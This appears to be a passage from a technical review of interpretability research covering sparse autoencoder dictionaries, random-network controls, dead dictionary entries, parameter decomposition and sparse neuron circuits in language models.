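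Extra entries can appear even when there is no superposition. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two features, A and B, in the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). When both features equal 1, the activation is (1, 1). A dictionary with entries for only these two directions has an activity penalty of 2λ on this input. If it also has an entry in the direction (0.71, 0.71), that entry alone can rebuild the activation with an activity of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. If A and B often occur together, training will favour the third entry. A person would easily interpret it as "A and B together", and increasing its activity would change the model's behaviour. The dictionary would therefore contain three usable features even though the layer represents only two.

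Dictionaries can also miss features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified autoencoder generally fails to recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. In one of its examples, three features have values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has its own dimension, while the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension and partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder recovers values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the second feature look weaker than the first, although it is the strongest, and makes the third look absent.

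The activation in this example would be the same if the true values were 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so neither the autoencoder nor any other method could tell the two cases apart, and neither could the network's later layers. Still, the example shows that an entry's activity can differ from the true value of a feature.

### Autoencoders on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it provides a control. If the usual tests of a dictionary measure what a network has learned, they should give much lower scores for a random network than for a trained one.

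Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix
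- the same, but with the trained vectors for the tokens left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, which should make its features impossible to describe

The researchers trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the residual stream had dimensions. The autoencoders used TopK instead of a penalty, keeping the 32 most active entries on each token and setting the rest to zero.

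A language model with 70 billion parameters described 100 randomly chosen entries from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with certain tokens marked and judged, from the description alone, whether those tokens activated the entry. The score was the AUC, so guessing would give 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to 0.5. In many cases, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits an earlier finding that the test could distinguish trained from random one-layer networks. The result held when some of the autoencoders were trained on a billion tokens.

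The features themselves differed, which shows that the trained networks had learned something the average score did not reflect. In the random models, most entries at every depth responded to one token or a few, such as "tasks" or "papers". In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader entries still had accurate descriptions.

A random network can have interpretable features because its input already has sparse structure. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z lists the feature values, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. If the network multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is (WD)z, which has the same few active features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that a random MLP can make its input look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters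 more.

A language model has tens of thousands of possible tokens but usually only a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors overlap even before training. A dictionary with a separate entry for each token in a random network may therefore describe real superposition. But this superposition did not result from training pressure to save space, so it does not explain why a trained network's neurons look redundant.

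Another control randomises the dictionary instead of the network. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values, and it scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common tests. Good scores on those tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's directions reflect the network's own structure.

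### Dead entries are not dead neurons

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had about 22 million dead entries. Unlike dead neurons, which are part of the network under study, these entries are part of the autoencoder. Deleting them would leave Claude unchanged, so they do not show that any part of it was inactive. The share of dead entries rose from 2% in the smallest of the three dictionaries to 65% in the largest, although all three described the same activations.

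Dictionary entries use ReLU, so they can die as ReLU neurons do. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) explains why this happens so often in large dictionaries.

For a fixed dictionary, finding the best list of activities for a given x is a hard optimisation problem. An autoencoder has to approximate the answer in one step, with a weighted sum and a ReLU for each entry. This is especially difficult when entries point in similar directions. If two entries are 26° apart, turning an activation from the first to the second should switch it from using only the first entry to using only the second. As the angle between entries shrinks, the best answer changes more abruptly and a single step approximates it less well. Some entries end up with negative ReLU inputs for every activation and stop learning, which Chaudhry and colleagues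 call feature starvation.

They tested this on artificial activations with 256 dimensions, made from 1,024 known directions with 16 active at a time. All the methods worked reasonably well when the directions were unrelated, but TopK lost over 95% of its entries when the directions were very similar, with an expected cosine of about 0.9. The data contained all 1,024 features in both cases, so the loss was not caused by a lack of features to represent.

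The researchers' own method reduces the penalty on entries that are often active and adds a small penalty on squared activity, which makes the best answer change more smoothly. About 41% of the entries still died when the directions were very similar. The comparison somewhat disadvantages TopK, because the researchers left out the extra training signals that people normally use with it to revive dead entries.

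### Splitting the weights into parts

A dictionary describes the activations that pass through a network, but not the weights that compute them. Parameter decomposition instead looks for mechanisms in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that the weights should contain the mechanisms that training creates, because the weights are what training changes.

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. It writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, each as large as the whole network, and trains the parts to meet three conditions: they must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any input, and each should be simple. For each input, the method estimates every part's importance from gradients, keeps the k most important parts and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

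This takes a great deal of memory, and the researcher has to guess k. The gradient estimates can also be wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address all three problems. They write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each part reads one direction, v_c, from its input and writes one direction, u_c, to its output. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can represent mechanisms in superposition.

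For every input, a small network assigns each part an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can end up at any strength from none to full. Training requires the output to stay the same under these random changes and penalises high values of g. A part can therefore have low importance only if the network can do without it on that input, both when it is removed alone and when other unimportant parts are removed with it. This is stricter than removing components one at a time, which misses duplicates.

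### Idle parts and shared neurons

The toy model of superposition shows how this could separate an idle mechanism from a shared one. Take three features whose directions are 120° apart in a layer with two neurons: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The natural parts of the weight matrix are its three columns, one for each feature. Suppose only the second feature is active, with a value of 1.

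| What is removed | Output for the three features |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 0 |
| First neuron | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| Second neuron | 0, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Parts for the first and third features | 0, 1, 0 |
| Part for the second feature | 0, 0, 0 |

Removing either neuron does some damage, so both neurons look shared. The result is clearer for the parts, since one is essential on this input and the other two are idle. If only the first feature were active, the first part would be the essential one. A dead part would have low importance on every input.

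Bushnaq and colleagues report that their method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models they tried. One of these models adds a second matrix that passes the hidden vector on unchanged. If the layer holds more features than dimensions, at least some parts of that matrix must serve several features. As shared mechanisms, those parts should have high importance on many different inputs.

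Two of the rival explanations can therefore both be true. Many mechanisms may share a neuron, while most of those mechanisms are inactive on any one input. Removing the neuron then does little damage to performance on a given task, because the removal affects only a small part of each mechanism and only a few of the mechanisms are active.

However, the method has its own bias. It penalises importance, which favours solutions in which most parts are idle, and it assumes that such solutions exist. Requiring it to preserve the output limits this bias but does not remove it. Applying the method to networks with random weights would be a useful control here too.

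### A language model in parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied parameter decomposition to a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, this was the largest model decomposed using its full range of training data. Llama-3.1-8B has about 120 times as many parameters.

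The new method chooses the values of r to do as much damage as possible, because random values can miss errors that cancel. Suppose 100 parts have low importance. Removing any one of the first 50 would raise the output by 0.01, and removing any one of the other 50 would lower it by 0.01. Random values of r would typically change the output by only about 0.03, but removing only the first 50 would raise it by 0.5. If the output barely changes even under the worst choice of r, the parts are much more likely to be idle.

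The parts in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, including the parts the model used to attend to the previous token. Removing one head would then slightly damage several mechanisms without destroying any, which is another reason single heads can seem dispensable. This is only one example, from a four-layer model, but it shows that removing a head can have little effect even if the head has no duplicate.

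The researchers also used the parts to manually change how the model predicts words about emotions, and the change worked as they expected. They compared their method with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP computes. The parts were about as easy to interpret and less likely to split one feature into several.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* tested whether such parts depend on the random start. It decomposed the same model using only two inputs, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found strong agreement between runs. This is more consistent than the results for dictionaries, but two short inputs are a very easy case.

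### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Dictionaries and parameter decomposition are both based on the belief that neurons are poor units. Part of the evidence came from circuits, small sets of units that can carry out a task while the experimenter ablates the others of the same kind. Circuits of dictionary features had seemed much smaller than circuits of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that most of this difference came from how researchers had defined and selected the neurons.

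They tested Llama-3.1-8B on whether a verb agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They chose each circuit using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types and tested it on 40 others. The margin is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. They scored each circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit − margin with everything ablated) / (intact margin − margin with everything ablated)

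If the margin is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit kept, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. It should be close to 0, since a high score would mean that units outside the circuit can do the task too. All the ablations replaced a unit's activation with its mean.

Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after its last matrix has mixed the neurons together. A single active neuron can change every number in that output, so it could look like thousands of units. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then used a more accurate method to estimate each neuron's importance, which closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. About 200 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, less than 0.05%, gave almost perfect faithfulness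 and completeness.

The researchers also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out by hand 23 with clear descriptions, in six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron's activity was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. But changing the group for the idea of a state did not alter the top answer.

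These results remove one argument against treating neurons as units, but they do not show that each neuron has a single meaning. In the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, no feature used more than seven neurons, so a task that needed ten features would involve at most 70 neurons, even though every neuron was polysemantic. Small circuits are therefore compatible with superposition, but they are much harder to reconcile with features spread evenly over whole layers, because 200 neurons would then carry only a tiny part of the signal. The neuron communities found in the same family of models also suggest that some behaviours depend on few neurons.

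The other 458,000 neurons were not necessarily idle. As in Han and colleagues' study, mean ablation preserves any contribution that a neuron makes equally to all the sentences, so such a neuron could be essential and still go uncounted. The attention heads also kept running.
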